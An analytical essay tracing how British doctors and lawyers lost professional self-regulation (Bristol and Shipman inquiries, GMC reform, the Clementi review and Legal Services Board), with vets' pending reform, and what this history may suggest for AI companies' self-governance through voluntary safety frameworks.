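# What the end of professional self-regulation suggests for AI industry self-governance

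## What self-regulation is and what it means to lose it

Under self-regulation, people or firms write the rules they must follow, judge who has broken them and choose the penalties. Doctors and lawyers in Britain regulated themselves this way for well over a century. Between about 2000 and 2012 they lost that power to regulators with outsiders on their boards and a second body overseeing them. The companies that build the most capable AI systems now govern themselves largely by pledges, and in late 2026 three of them, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are planning a standards body of their own. Whether the professions' history is a guide to those companies' future depends a good deal on how much power the professions had and how much of it they gave up.

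### The jobs a regulator does

Regulation involves several jobs: setting standards, controlling entry to the trade, monitoring the people in it, investigating complaints, adjudicating and penalising. Adjudicating means deciding whether someone broke a rule and what the penalty should be. It differs from investigating and bringing the case, as a judge's work differs from a prosecutor's.

Vets in Britain are a useful example because they still more or less regulate themselves. The Royal College of Veterinary Surgeons (RCVS), founded in 1844, has regulated them under Acts of Parliament since 1881, and vets elect members of its governing council. *Reform of the Veterinary Surgeons Act 1966* (2026), a consultation paper from Defra, the UK's environment ministry, lists the college's duties. The *Governance Handbook* (2026) of the General Medical Council (GMC), the independent regulator of doctors,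 lists the GMC's. Suppose a dog or a human patient dies after a routine operation and somebody complains. The table below lists who does each job in the two cases.

| Job | For a vet, under self-regulation | For a doctor, under an independent regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | The RCVS issues guidance on professional conduct | The GMC sets standards of care and behaviour |
| Controlling entry | The RCVS supervises veterinary education and keeps the register | The GMC oversees medical education and keeps the register |
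| Monitoring | The RCVS accredits practices, but the 1966 Act covers only individual vets and not the businesses that employ them | The GMC works with employers to confirm that doctors keep up to date |
| Investigating | The RCVS | The GMC |
| Adjudicating | The RCVS, with appeal to the Privy Council | A separate tribunal service |
| Penalising | The RCVS, through its register | The GMC, which carries out the tribunal's decision |

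The first few rows of the two columns are similar. The columns differ in who governs the organisation and who judges the case. Here, an independent regulator means a body with legal powers whose decision-makers are not chosen by the people it regulates. The GMC's council has twelve members, all appointed by the Privy Council (formally a body of advisers to the monarch). Six come from the professions the GMC regulates, and six are lay members, meaning people who do not belong to those professions. The GMC does not count a retired doctor as lay.

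Smith writes in *Development of ethical guidance for medical practitioners by the General Medical Council* that lay members are meant to act as disinterested members of the public who can speak for the consumer. Smith adds that a lay member on a disciplinary case may have to judge matters that need medical training, and the independence that qualifies them for the seat doesn't help them do this. The usual compromise is a panel with both lay and medical members.

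The other difference is that the GMC investigates a doctor and presents the case, but the Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service hears it. The two are not fully separate, because the tribunal service is legally a committee of the GMC, though the GMC's council can make standing orders for that committee only on its finances and its members' training. The Health and Care Professions Council (HCPC), which regulates paramedics, physiotherapists and several other health professions, launched a similar service in April 2017. Its *Health and Care Professions Tribunal Service* page explains that decisions should be "made separately to the investigation process".

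The Professional Standards Authority oversees the GMC, and vets have no equivalent body. It is a meta-regulator, meaning that it oversees regulators rather than practitioners. The authority says it oversees ten statutory bodies, reviews their performance and scrutinises their decisions about who is fit to practise. If a tribunal's decision is too weak to protect the public, the authority can take it to the High Court. Its reviews run in a three-year cycle, with one intensive review and two years of lighter monitoring, and according to the HCPC they cover standards, education, registration and fitness to practise. Fitness to practise includes investigation, adjudication and penalty.

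Even the veterinary profession does not regulate itself entirely, since the Privy Council approves the RCVS's rules and hears appeals from its disciplinary proceedings. Pure self-regulation is rare, so a workable definition has to allow for some government involvement. *Self Regulation and the Professions* defines an arrangement as self-regulation if a professional or industry body has primary responsibility for writing and enforcing the rules, whatever else the state does. The veterinary profession meets this definition despite the Privy Council's role.

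### The bargain between state and profession

The usual explanation for why a state would give such powers to the people it wants to control starts with clients' inability to judge expert work. Even afterwards, someone who hires a doctor or a lawyer often cannot tell whether the work was good. A patient who recovers might have recovered anyway, and a client who loses in court may have had a hopeless case. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which the client (the principal) depends on an expert (the agent) who knows more and whose effort the client cannot check.

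*Why is UK medicine no longer a self-regulating profession* (Dixon-Woods, Yeung and Bosk, 2011) describes the arrangement that the British state adopted for medicine in the nineteenth century. The state endorsed the profession's right to govern itself, and in return the profession undertook to guarantee the competence and conduct of every member. Patients then had no need to assess individual doctors, because they could rely on membership of the profession as assurance.

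The profession gets valuable privileges from the deal. Lester (2016), in *Self-Regulation in Professional Communities*, distinguishes reserved functions, which only qualified members may perform, from reserved titles such as "architect" or "solicitor", which only they may use. Statutes create both, and governments have commonly left their oversight to bodies run by practitioners, which lets a profession decide who may earn a living from the work.

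The guarantee is worth something only if the profession has a reason to honour it. In theory, that reason is its members' shared reputation. *Self-Regulation* (Ogus, 1997), a survey of the legal and economic literature, explains why. Once clients trust the profession, any member can profit by doing cheaper, worse work while still charging for the profession's good name. But each bad job damages the other members' standing, so the profession as a body has a motive to catch the offender. Ogus also reports a model by other economists, which predicts that such schemes will last where members' work is cheap to monitor, where there are few local markets and where customers can easily move to another supplier.

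*An Economic Analysis of Self-Regulation*, by Chaserant and Harnay, uses a formal model to reach a similar result for lawyers. High quality is more likely when the profession regulates the market than when nobody does, because the profession's reputation gives clients information that one lawyer's reputation cannot. The model compares self-regulation only with no regulation, so it gives no reason to prefer a profession's own regulator to an independent one.

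### The case for and the case against

Defenders of self-regulation point first to expertise. Practitioners know the work and what is technically possible, so they write better-informed rules at lower cost than officials could. Ogus adds that monitoring and enforcement also cost less when the regulator and the regulated trust each other, which matters most in fields such as advertising, where nobody can define good conduct precisely and an adversarial relationship would do harm. A body with informal procedures can also change its rules faster than a government can.

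The last argument for self-regulation, that it saves taxpayers money, is weaker than it looks because an industry can pay for its regulator without running it. Ogus writes that taxpayers typically pay for an independent agency, whereas the members of a self-regulating industry pay for their own regulator. But the GMC is independent and charges doctors registration fees, and Defra proposes the same for a reformed vets' regulator.

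Lawyers and economists object to self-regulation for different reasons. Lawyers object to the concentration of power. A single body that makes the rules, interprets them, tries the accused and passes sentence violates the separation of powers, and it answers to no electorate. It may also be too lenient, because the people who judge a colleague share that colleague's training and habits and may one day face a similar complaint. Dixon-Woods and her colleagues concluded that the collegial model in British medicine was enough to keep most doctors "good" but left the profession exposed to the few who were unwilling or unable to meet its standards.

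Economists suspect the profession of being too strict, at least with outsiders. A body that controls entry can raise its members' incomes by keeping newcomers out. It can also ban advertising as undignified, which stops clients from comparing prices. A regulator is said to be captured when it comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control, and Ogus quotes the economist John Kay's remark that under self-regulation capture "is there from the outset". There is some evidence that professional restrictions raise earnings, but it is uneven. Higher pay might reflect longer training, but studies that separated the two effects found strong signs of inflated earnings among lawyers, dentists, sellers of eyeglasses and dry cleaners. Results for architects and other medical professions were less clear, and one general study found a significant link between licensing and earnings in about half of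 the systems it examined. Some scholars also doubt the theory itself. Barry Weingast pointed out that many of the restrictions professions place on themselves cost their members money, which is hard to explain by greed alone.

These complaints are compatible. A profession can be hard on people who want to get in and soft on people who are already there.

Ogus reports that, in studies of advertising and commodity exchanges, self-regulatory bodies began to enforce their rules aggressively only when they saw a threat that public agencies would step in. The threat can therefore achieve some of what actual regulation would. But it has to be believable, and Ogus notes that an industry may doubt it because intervention is costly.

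A further objection is that a self-regulating body may also represent its profession. Representation means promoting the interests of a profession or an industry, and it includes lobbying. Many professions keep it separate from regulation. Doctors, for example, are regulated by the GMC, while various royal colleges set specialist training and speak for their specialties. The RCVS is unusual in being both a regulator and a royal college. A royal college's professional leadership is wider than lobbying, but Defra counts advocacy for the profession as a normal part of it. Britain's competition authority, the CMA, found an "inherent tension" between professional obligations and wider public responsibilities where one organisation does both jobs without adequate separation. The RCVS disagrees, saying its leadership role has let it act in the public interest where Parliament gave it no legal powers.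 That is a fair point about a gap in the statute, but Parliament could equally well close the gap by amending it.

### Five arrangements, from pledge to state agency

Ogus sorts the many forms of self-regulation along two dimensions. One is autonomy from government, from rules wholly private to a firm or group, through schemes in which representatives of the public take part without having the final word, to rules that a minister or public authority must approve. The other is legal force, from standards that are purely optional, through norms backed by ostracism, to rules that the courts will enforce. The two can come apart, but for most purposes a single scale is enough:

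1. A voluntary pledge. A firm announces what it will do. No law requires the promise and no outside body can enforce it.
2. An industry body. Firms join an association with a common code, and the association can criticise or expel a member that breaks it. A member that dislikes the code can leave.
3. A supervised self-regulator. The industry still pays for the body, but its rules bind members by law and need a government agency's approval. FINRA, which regulates brokers in the United States, works this way.
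4. An independent regulator under a meta-regulator. The GMC and the Professional Standards Authority are an example.
5. A direct state agency. Public officials write the rules, issue the licences and punish breaches, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medicines.

Two steps on this scale are larger than the others: the step from an industry body to a supervised self-regulator, which a firm can no longer choose to leave, and the step from there to an independent regulator, where the profession no longer chooses the decision-makers.

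The vets' college, with its elected members and its rules subject to the Privy Council, sits at about the third step. Doctors and lawyers in Britain started from roughly the same place. What people call the end of self-regulation was in most cases a move from there to the fourth step. The state did not take over regulation. Doctors still pay for the GMC and fill half the seats on its council. The change, as the Canadian medical journal CMAJ summed it up, is that they no longer outnumber the lay members. Dixon-Woods and her co-authors write that the profession lost its place as senior partner in regulating doctors, which implies that it remained a partner. Lester describes a similar trend across public-sector professions, with more state oversight and governing bodies rebalanced in favour of lay members.

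Vets may be the next profession to lose self-regulation. Defra's consultation proposed a board of up to twelve people, half of them lay, appointed on merit rather than elected. Licence fees would cover the costs, and a body like the Professional Standards Authority might oversee the regulator. The UK Government then published a white paper, *Our vision for a thriving veterinary sector* (2026), in July. According to the trade news site MRCVSonline, the main vets' association welcomed its plan to separate regulation from professional leadership under an independent oversight body, and the RCVS also backed the proposals. The college had already been asking for an appointed board, to remove any risk of the profession "setting and marking its own homework". A profession can apparently want to lose self-regulation, or at least prefer losing it to defending it.

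Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. They are close to the first step, because each writes its own safety framework and largely judges for itself whether it has complied. A safety framework is a published document that states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The law covers these companies only partly. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the European Union's threshold for extra duties on the largest models as in force, an American reporting order as revoked and a British code as non-statutory. These companies are therefore well short of the point from which doctors and lawyers began.

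## Doctors in the United Kingdom

The Medical Act 1858 created the body that became the General Medical Council, which kept the register of qualified doctors. For most of the next 150 years, doctors held most of the council's seats and decided which of their colleagues were fit to stay on the register. They lost that control in stages between 2002 and 2012, after public inquiries into two scandals, over children's heart surgery in Bristol and the murder of patients by Harold Shipman, a family doctor.

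### How doctors policed doctors

The council could strike a doctor off for "serious professional misconduct", but until the 1980s it interpreted that term very narrowly. *Healthcare scandals and the failings of doctors* (Mannion, Davies and colleagues, 2019) reports that most cases concerned sexual behaviour and that the council was generally reluctant to pursue incompetence.

Self-regulation also depended on somebody reporting the doctor. Nurses and managers often lacked the knowledge or the standing to question a senior doctor. Other doctors had both, but until fairly recently professional codes treated criticism of a colleague's skill as misconduct in itself. And because the NHS, the state health service, employs most health professionals in the country, anyone who made trouble at one hospital risked being refused work at every other.

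Two surgeons at the Bristol Royal Infirmary kept operating on babies and small children for years while too many of their patients died. Mannion and colleagues put the deaths at up to 35. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist at the hospital, had collected figures on the operations and warned senior colleagues. In 1998 the GMC struck off one of the surgeons and the hospital's chief executive, who was also a doctor. In July 2001 the public inquiry, led by the lawyer Ian Kennedy, found that nobody had clear responsibility for checking the quality of care. It called for a new body to oversee the GMC and the other health regulators.

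Shipman killed about 250 patients between the early 1970s and 1998. In 1976 a court convicted him of forging prescriptions to feed his own addiction to an opiate painkiller, but the GMC sent him a warning letter and let him keep practising. Dame Janet Smith, the judge who led the inquiry into the murders, examined the GMC in the inquiry's fifth report, in December 2004. She concluded that the council had too often looked after doctors when its job was to look after patients. She thought this was partly because doctors elected most of the council, and elected members tend to feel that they represent their voters. She recommended ending the elected majority, and she also wanted the GMC to stop judging cases it had investigated and brought itself.

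### Why it ended when it did

Dixon-Woods and colleagues begin their explanation with the nineteenth-century bargain, in which the profession vouched for every member. Collegial pressure kept most doctors up to standard, but one "unwilling, incapable or indifferent" doctor was enough to break the promise.

Hospitals could in principle have caught the doctors the profession missed, but NHS administration was too weak to do so. As a result, there was no backup when the profession's own controls failed.

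All this had been true since the founding of the profession, so it can't explain why self-regulation ended around 2000 rather than in 1900 or 1950. Dixon-Woods and her co-authors argue that the scandals of the mid-1990s onwards came at an unusually bad time for doctors. The public was furious and less deferential than before, and people were listening to the profession's critics. Since the early 1990s, governments had also become keener to manage public services directly. In these conditions the scandals "provoked and legitimised" the loss of the profession's powers by giving ministers a reason to act and protecting them from the charge of attacking doctors.

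A rival explanation is that the state would have taken these powers anyway and the scandals only gave it the opportunity. Several facts support this. Managers had been gaining power relative to doctors in the NHS since the 1980s, as Mannion and colleagues describe. The government's NHS Plan of July 2000 proposed a council to oversee the health regulators, a year before the Bristol inquiry recommended one. The new rules also covered dentists, opticians and others who had nothing to do with Bristol or Shipman. Lawyers in England and Wales lost self-regulation in the same decade without any comparable scandal.

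There is also evidence that the inquiries mattered in their own right. Ministers reformed the council twice in six years. *The Medical Act 1983 (Amendment) Order 2002* cut it from 104 members to 35 and raised the lay share to 40 per cent, but left elected doctors with a majority. After the fifth Shipman report, ministers abolished the elections. The same party was in power throughout and its general views on managing public services had not changed much, so the obvious difference is the report. Similarly, the GMC had planned to introduce periodic checks on doctors' competence in April 2005, but the government halted the scheme within weeks of the report, which had criticised it as too weak.

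These two explanations overlap, since Dixon-Woods and her colleagues also treat scandal as one force among several. The long-term pressure probably explains why the change was so broad, reaching even professions with clean records. The inquiries better explain how far it went in medicine. Nobody can say whether a government with the same ambitions would have got as far without the Shipman case.

The phrase "bad apples" can also mislead. Mannion and colleagues contrast it with "bad barrels", meaning organisations that tolerate poor practice, and "bad cellars", meaning a whole health system that does. Inquiries into medical scandals have repeatedly found that colleagues, often senior doctors, knew about the problem and either did nothing or acted ineffectively. So the doctors who failed to control a bad colleague were mostly the "good" doctors for whom collegial control was supposed to be working.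 But Mannion and colleagues warn against blaming only the system, because evidence is growing that a small number of doctors attract a large share of the complaints.

### What the government imposed

The Health and Social Care Act 2008 and the orders that followed it made the central changes. In January 2009 a council of 24 appointed members took over, half of them doctors and half lay. It shrank to its present twelve members in 2013. Dame Janet Smith had objected to council members owing their seats to doctors' votes, and appointment ended that.

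In 2008 the GMC also changed the standard of proof in its hearings. Until then a panel had to be sure that an allegation was true, as a jury must in a criminal trial. Now it needs only to find the allegation more likely than not, as in a civil claim. Suppose a patient says that a doctor touched her improperly, the doctor denies it, and the panel thinks she is probably telling the truth but has some doubt. The panel now finds the allegation proved, whereas before the change it would have made no finding against the doctor and he would have kept his licence. The health ministry told Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, that the civil standard lets regulators act on conduct that "isn't serious enough for a criminal conviction". This confuses how serious the conduct must be with how certain the panel must be, and the 2008 change concerned only certainty. A better defence is that a hearing exists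 to protect future patients, who bear the risk if a probably dangerous doctor goes back to work.

Revalidation, the periodic check on every licensed doctor, began in December 2012. Each doctor has a yearly appraisal, which covers evidence of continuing education, complaints, things that went wrong, and feedback from patients and colleagues. Every five years a senior doctor known as a responsible officer, usually at the doctor's main employer, reviews these appraisals. The officer recommends that the GMC renew the licence or put off the decision, or reports that the doctor has not taken part. The GMC then decides. Unlike the old system, revalidation covers doctors nobody has complained about. It probably would not have stopped Shipman, who was popular with his patients and could have attended courses and collected good feedback while committing his murders.

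The government set up a body to oversee the GMC, as the Bristol inquiry had asked. It started work in 2003 under another name and became the Professional Standards Authority (PSA) in 2012. Its strongest power, under section 29 of the 2002 Act that set it up, is to challenge a panel's final decision in the High Court or the equivalent court in Scotland or Northern Ireland. The court decides the matter, since the PSA cannot strike anyone off or replace the panel's penalty with its own. The PSA can challenge a decision only for being too weak, and a doctor who thinks the penalty too harsh has to bring a separate appeal.

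Staff at the Professional Standards Authority (PSA) read every decision it receives, but the PSA takes very few to court. If a decision worries them, they obtain all the evidence and judge whether the outcome is arguably insufficient, and a panel then meets to decide whether to appeal. The PSA's *Learning points Bulletin* (2026) reports that from April to September 2026 the PSA received 1,055 decisions across all ten regulators, sent back 143 written criticisms on 106 cases (about one decision in ten), and lodged six appeals (about one in 175). The most common theme was inadequate reasoning, with 43 of the criticisms.

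Outside the courts, the PSA influences the GMC mostly through publicity. It publishes its performance reviews and can take serious concerns to ministers or Parliament. The law requires the GMC to co-operate with the PSA but does not give the PSA an enforceable right to the GMC's documents. The Privy Council, not the PSA, can direct the GMC to perform a neglected duty and, if the GMC refuses, perform the duty itself.

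### The adjudicator that never opened

Dame Janet Smith's proposal to take the judging of cases away from the GMC became law but was later reversed. The 2008 Act created the Office of the Health Professions Adjudicator, a separate public body that would hear cases against doctors and, in time, other health professionals. The GMC would have investigated and prosecuted cases, but it would not have run or staffed the court-like body that decided them.

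The office legally came into existence in 2010 and was due to start hearing cases in 2011. The coalition government that took power in May 2010 was cutting public spending and the number of public bodies, and it decided that the GMC could achieve enough separation internally at less cost. Parliament abolished the office in the Health and Social Care Act 2012, before it had heard any cases. Meanwhile, the GMC set up the Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service, which began work in June 2012 under a former judge.

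For its first few years, the tribunal service existed only at the GMC's discretion. In 2014 the Department of Health consulted on making it a statutory committee of the GMC, to "strengthen and protect the independence of decision ...". In the consultation outcome, *Changing how the GMC decides on doctors’ fitness to practise*, the government reported strong support for a firmer separation and called a statutory committee "the right means of achieving this". The change took effect at the end of 2015. Doctors' cases therefore go before a tribunal that the GMC funds but may not instruct, a much weaker separation than the 2008 Act had promised.

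The compromise led to a right of appeal that is still causing trouble. An organisation that judges its own cases has no need to appeal against the judgments. Once the tribunal could reach conclusions that the GMC disliked, the GMC wanted a way to challenge them, and the same reform gave it one under section 40A of the Medical Act 1983. The GMC became the only health regulator in the country with a statutory right to appeal against its own tribunal's decisions, and the PSA kept its power over the same decisions.

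### What the new system has and hasn't done

Ian Paterson, a breast surgeon, invented or exaggerated cancer risks and operated on women who didn't need it. Mannion and colleagues put the number of these women at more than 500, across NHS and private hospitals. A court jailed him in 2017. He operated until 2011, eight years after the overseer began work and two years after doctors lost their majority on the council, so neither change stopped him. His case isn't fair evidence against revalidation, which started after he had stopped. But it does suggest a limit to all the reforms at the top. They changed who judges a doctor once a case arrives, but cases still arrive late or never if colleagues keep quiet or employers don't listen.

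The volume of complaints is no easier to interpret. The GMC has lately received about 8,600 enquiries a year about doctors' fitness to practise, according to Medical Protection, which defends doctors in such cases, and fewer than 2 per cent end with the doctor suspended or struck off. Medical Protection takes this as a sign that people refer far too many doctors, but a patients' group could see it as leniency. It is hard to choose between the two readings without knowing how many of the enquiries were well founded.

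Doctors complain that the system is unfair, most seriously that it is racially biased. The GMC has acknowledged that employers referred ethnic minority doctors and doctors trained abroad at disproportionate rates, and it set a target of ending this by 2026. The gap has since fallen by 57 per cent, according to *GMC reports progress in reducing BAME disproportionate referrals* (2026), on the law-firm news site Fitness to Practise News. *GMC research finds case characteristics, not protected characteristics ...* (2026), on the same site, covers a GMC analysis of ten years of cases. Outcomes tracked criminal convictions, the type and severity of the allegation and who had made the referral, and the GMC found no reliable independent link with characteristics such as race. This is somewhat reassuring about the stages after referral. But because the source of the referral helps predict a bad outcome,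 an analysis that treats the referral as a neutral fact about the case will miss part of the unfairness if employers refer some groups too readily.

Another complaint is that fear of the GMC makes doctors defensive, and many doctors saw the case of Hadiza Bawa-Garba as proof. In 2015 a jury convicted Bawa-Garba, a trainee children's doctor, of gross negligence manslaughter over the death of a six-year-old boy on an overstretched ward. The tribunal suspended her for a year. The GMC appealed, and in January 2018 the High Court ordered her struck off, but the Court of Appeal reversed this in August. Many doctors concluded that one terrible shift could end a career, and that honest notes about their own mistakes might be used against them.

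Revalidation depends on those notes. Doctors are supposed to write candidly in them about what went wrong, but the disciplinary process gives them a reason not to. In June 2018, a government review of the affair by the surgeon Norman Williams recommended that the GMC should have no power to demand such material. This conflict is consistent with the warning from Dixon-Woods and colleagues that the new balance of power might bring its own risks.

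### The draft Order of 2026

Williams also recommended that the GMC lose its right of appeal, to repair doctors' trust in it, and that the PSA alone should challenge tribunal decisions. The government agreed. A review that the GMC had commissioned made the same recommendation in 2019, and the GMC accepted the review in full. For nearly eight years this was settled policy, but no government enacted it. As late as January 2026, the GMC's chief executive told a committee of MPs that the government meant to remove the right.

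On 24 March 2026 ministers proposed to keep it. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Reforming the General Medical Council legislative framework* (2026) sets out a draft General Medical Council Order to replace most of the Medical Act 1983. Much of the draft reduces Parliament's control over the GMC, which could, for instance, change its registration requirements "without a lengthy Parliamentary process". The GMC would have to publish its arrangements for engaging the public and report separately on each part of the UK. As Williams advised, it could not require reflective notes for disciplinary purposes. Versions for nurses and the professions under the HCPC are to follow, modelled on this Order.

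While the GMC would gain freedom over its rules, its individual decisions would come under closer watch. A ministerial statement of the same day, in Parallel Parliament's record (2026), traces these changes to a review by Lord Mann of antisemitism and other racism in the NHS. Ministers had commissioned it in October 2025, after several prominent GMC cases about doctors' alleged antisemitism. The main changes over who can challenge what are these:

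| Subject | Law before the Order | March 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Final tribunal decision | The PSA and the GMC may both appeal | Both keep the right |
| Interim restrictions while a case is open | Neither may appeal | Both may appeal |
| Decision by GMC case examiners, without a tribunal hearing | The PSA has no power to seek a revision | The PSA may ask for a revision |
| The GMC's information and documents | The GMC must co-operate with the PSA | The PSA may demand what it needs and ask the High Court to enforce the demand |

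Doctors' organisations objected mainly to the GMC's appeal right. The medical defence body MDDUS called it a "U-turn". Medical Protection's *Reforming the GMC* argues that the right is redundant because the PSA already does the job better, having won 88 per cent of its appeals since 2016, against 70 per cent for the GMC. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a body that appeals only in its safest cases will win a larger share of them, and the GMC has appealed more often. The GMC has brought appeals concerning 60 doctors since 2016, while the PSA has brought 26 of its own in GMC cases since 2012. But those counts don't show that the PSA would have let the other cases go, because it generally stays out of a case when the GMC has already appealed. The real disagreement is over whether a regulator should be able to appeal against its own tribunal, which a PSA director told MPs in 2018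 gives it "two bites of the cherry".

The *Letter before claim* (2026), sent on 15 June by the BMA, the doctors' trade union, threatened to take the government to court for misleading the people it was consulting. Ministers had presented the appeal rights as Lord Mann's recommendations while his review was still unpublished. When the review appeared on 4 June, it recommended only that the government consult on them. On interim decisions, Mann wrote that he supported rights for the "GMC and/or PSA", and most of his reasoning was about the PSA. The BMA is right that the consultation and the review relied circularly on each other. Its case is weaker if it means that Mann was neutral, since he plainly favoured more routes of appeal and pointed to the GMC's record of successful appeals.

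The Department of Health and Social Care extended the deadline to 21 July so that people could comment on the Mann review. The Professional Standards Authority backed extending its own appeal power to interim decisions but asked for clearer safeguards on the power to have case examiners' decisions revised. The GMC (2026) only noted the proposal to keep its right of appeal, and said it looked forward to the Order going before Parliament in the autumn.

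Instead, the Department of Health and Social Care opened a second consultation on 3 December. Its *Reconsultation on reforming the General Medical Council's legislative framework* (2026) set out a revised draft Order and asked specifically about oversight of the GMC's fitness to practise decisions. The BMA had asked ministers, at the least, to remove the GMC's right of appeal from the draft and consult on it again. The consultation closes on 11 February 2027, and the Order will then need votes in both the Westminster and Scottish parliaments. Until it passes, the GMC keeps the right of appeal that the government agreed to abolish in 2018.

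## Lawyers in England and Wales

Lawyers in England and Wales lost self-regulation in the same decade as doctors, but without a scandal like Bristol or Shipman. The case against them came from thousands of ordinary complaints about slow work and surprise bills, and from economists' objections to rules that limited competition. The two main branches of the profession are solicitors, who advise clients and handle most legal business, and barristers, who mostly argue cases in court. The Law Society ran the solicitors' branch and the Bar Council ran the barristers'. Each body wrote the rules for its members, handled complaints against them and lobbied for them.

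### Complaints, a fine and the competition authorities

In the 1990s, clients with complaints about solicitors had to take them to an office that the solicitors' own association, the Law Society, funded and managed. By the end of the decade, more than 10,000 cases were waiting there. In *Review of the Regulatory Framework for Legal Services in England and Wales*, Clementi (2004) held the Society's leaders partly responsible because they had restricted the money for handling complaints in the mid-1990s. He found it hard to see this as anything other than the Society putting its members ahead of the public. He also cited a Consumers' Association survey in which delay was the biggest cause of dissatisfaction with lawyers.

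Parliament at first left the Law Society in charge of complaints, but the Access to Justice Act 1999 allowed ministers to appoint a commissioner who could demand a plan for handling them, set targets and fine the Society if it fell short. Ministers did not fill the post until 2004. In 2006 the commissioner, Zahida Manzoor, fined the Society £250,000 for an inadequate plan. The government had already decided on a larger reform, so the fine can't have caused it.

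The Office of Fair Trading, then the competition authority, reported in March 2001 that many of the professions' rules were unduly restrictive. Barristers, for instance, generally took work only through a solicitor, so a client often had to pay two lawyers. The Bar later proposed to relax this rule, but Clementi thought it would not have done so without the competition authority. In a 2002 government consultation, consumers said they lacked confidence in self-regulation alone.

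In July 2003 the ministry responsible for legal services called the system "outdated, inflexible, over-complex and insufficiently accountable or transparent" and appointed Sir David Clementi, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, to recommend a replacement.

### One body with two jobs

Clementi objected mainly that the Law Society and the Bar Council both regulated lawyers and represented them. He thought a regulator should put the public first and a representative body should put its members first, and he did not believe that one council could do both consistently. Both bodies had fought for higher fees for legal aid, which is legal help funded by the state. Clementi thought this was reasonable for a lawyers' association but hard to reconcile with a duty to the public. The same conflict arose over competition, because a council deciding whether outsiders could do its members'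 work was also deciding whether those members should lose income. The Bar had fought to keep solicitors out of the higher courts, and the Law Society had struggled over opening conveyancing to others.

Some members were also unhappy with the arrangement. Many high-street solicitors complained that the Law Society had not defended them when Parliament opened their work to competition. Clementi found that the Bar Council favoured barristers in independent practice over those employed by companies and public bodies.

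The councils were built for representation. The Law Society's council had 105 members, five of them lay, and the Bar Council had about 120, none of them lay. Each body changed its head every year. Clementi thought this gave the head a reason to avoid trouble and too little time to see a difficult change through.

Much of this evidence consists of examples and submissions, and Clementi accepted that each of the restrictive rules might have served the public. He also thought that the professions' disciplinary systems worked "reasonably well". His complaint was about incentives, and that clients had no good reason to trust decisions lawyers made about other lawyers, even when those decisions were right. He did not accuse a profession of protecting its worst members, as Dame Janet Smith did.

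### The models and the compromise

Clementi considered three designs. Under Model A, a single new authority would take over all regulation from the professional bodies. Under Model B, the professional bodies would keep regulating, with a new Legal Services Board (LSB) overseeing them. Model B+ added to Model B a requirement that each body separate its regulatory arm from its representative arm.

He accepted that Model A was simpler. It would give clearer lines of responsibility and more distance from the profession, and a single regulator could set consistent rules for the same work, whoever did it. He wrote that someone starting from scratch might well prefer it. But he chose B+, partly because he expected lawyers to take rules more seriously if their own profession helped make them. B+ was also easier to introduce, because most staff would stay where they were, and it made the profession's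 independence from government more visible. According to the Law Gazette, he called this model "co-regulation".

Critics could point out that financial services tried something similar in the 1990s, with several industry bodies under an overseer, and that Parliament replaced it with a single regulator. Clementi answered that banks and insurers had no real history of self-regulation, and that a failing law firm does not threaten the whole economy as a failing bank can. The second point is stronger, because a history of self-regulation explains why lawyers would resist a single regulator but doesn't show that clients would be worse off with one.

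The government welcomed the report the day it was published, and Falconer (2004), the minister who had commissioned it, told Parliament that he would judge reform by "the benefits it delivers for the consumer". The Legal Services Act 2007 followed most of Clementi's plan but changed who formally held regulatory power. Clementi had wanted the Legal Services Board (LSB) to hold all of it and delegate to professional bodies it judged competent. The Act instead named the Law Society, the Bar Council and several smaller bodies as "approved regulators" and required them to keep their regulatory work separate. The Law Society therefore delegates its powers to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), and the Bar Council delegates to the Bar Standards Board. The LSB's *Statement of Censure* (2026) still describes the Law Society as the approved regulator for solicitors, almost two decades after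 it stopped regulating them in practice.

### Keeping representation out of regulation

The 2007 Act requires the LSB to make internal governance rules, which keep a professional body from steering its regulatory arm. A regulatory board must have a lay chair and a lay majority, and nobody may hold a decision-making role in both the professional body and its regulatory arm. The regulatory arm decides its own strategy and budget. The professional body remains legally responsible for regulation, so it may ask for enough information to confirm that the regulatory arm is doing the work properly.

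A ban on solicitors holding their clients' money would protect clients from theft but cost firms the interest on that money. If the SRA proposed one, the Law Society could campaign against it and answer the SRA's consultation, as a consumer group could. It could not order the SRA to drop the plan, threaten the SRA's budget or put one of its own council members on the SRA's board.

This is still less separation than doctors have, since the GMC has never belonged to the BMA. In 2016 the CMA called for full independence for legal regulators, according to *CMA final report* on the trade news site Legal Futures. The Ministry of Justice had planned complete separation but dropped the plan a year later and left the LSB to tighten its rules instead, according to Legal Futures' *MoJ formally rules out review of legal regulation*. The SRA became a separate company in 2021 but stayed within the Law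 Society's group.

### The board's powers

The LSB is a meta-regulator. Lloyd (2026), in *The Legal Services Board Independent Public Bodies Review*, counted nine approved regulators under it, covering more than 197,000 lawyers. It has a lay chair and a lay majority, and budgeted for 46.5 full-time staff in 2026–27. Its powers over a regulator increase in severity:

1. **Approving rules.** A regulator generally needs the LSB's consent before it changes its rules.
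2. **Setting targets.** The LSB can set performance targets, or direct the regulator to set them, and monitor the results.
3. **Giving directions.** It can order a regulator to take particular steps, and ask the High Court to enforce the order.
4. **Censure and fines.** It can publish a formal statement of blame, or impose a financial penalty.
5. **Taking over.** In serious cases it can exercise some of the regulator's functions itself, or nominate somebody else to do so.
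6. **Recommending removal.** It can advise the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for justice, to cancel a body's status as an approved regulator. The minister makes the final decision.

On paper, these powers go well beyond those of the PSA, which cannot fine or direct the GMC, but they are awkward to use. A fine on the SRA would come out of solicitors' practising fees, so careful firms would share the cost of the regulator's mistakes. Removing the SRA would require another body ready to regulate most of the country's lawyers.

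Since October 2010, individual clients' complaints have gone to the Legal Ombudsman, which the Office for Legal Complaints runs independently of the professions. The LSB appoints the office's members and approves its budget, but does not decide complaints itself. A client complains to the lawyer first and then, if the answer is unsatisfactory, to the ombudsman, who can order an apology, a reduced bill or compensation of up to £50,000. When Clementi wrote, the limit at the Law Society's complaints service was £5,000.

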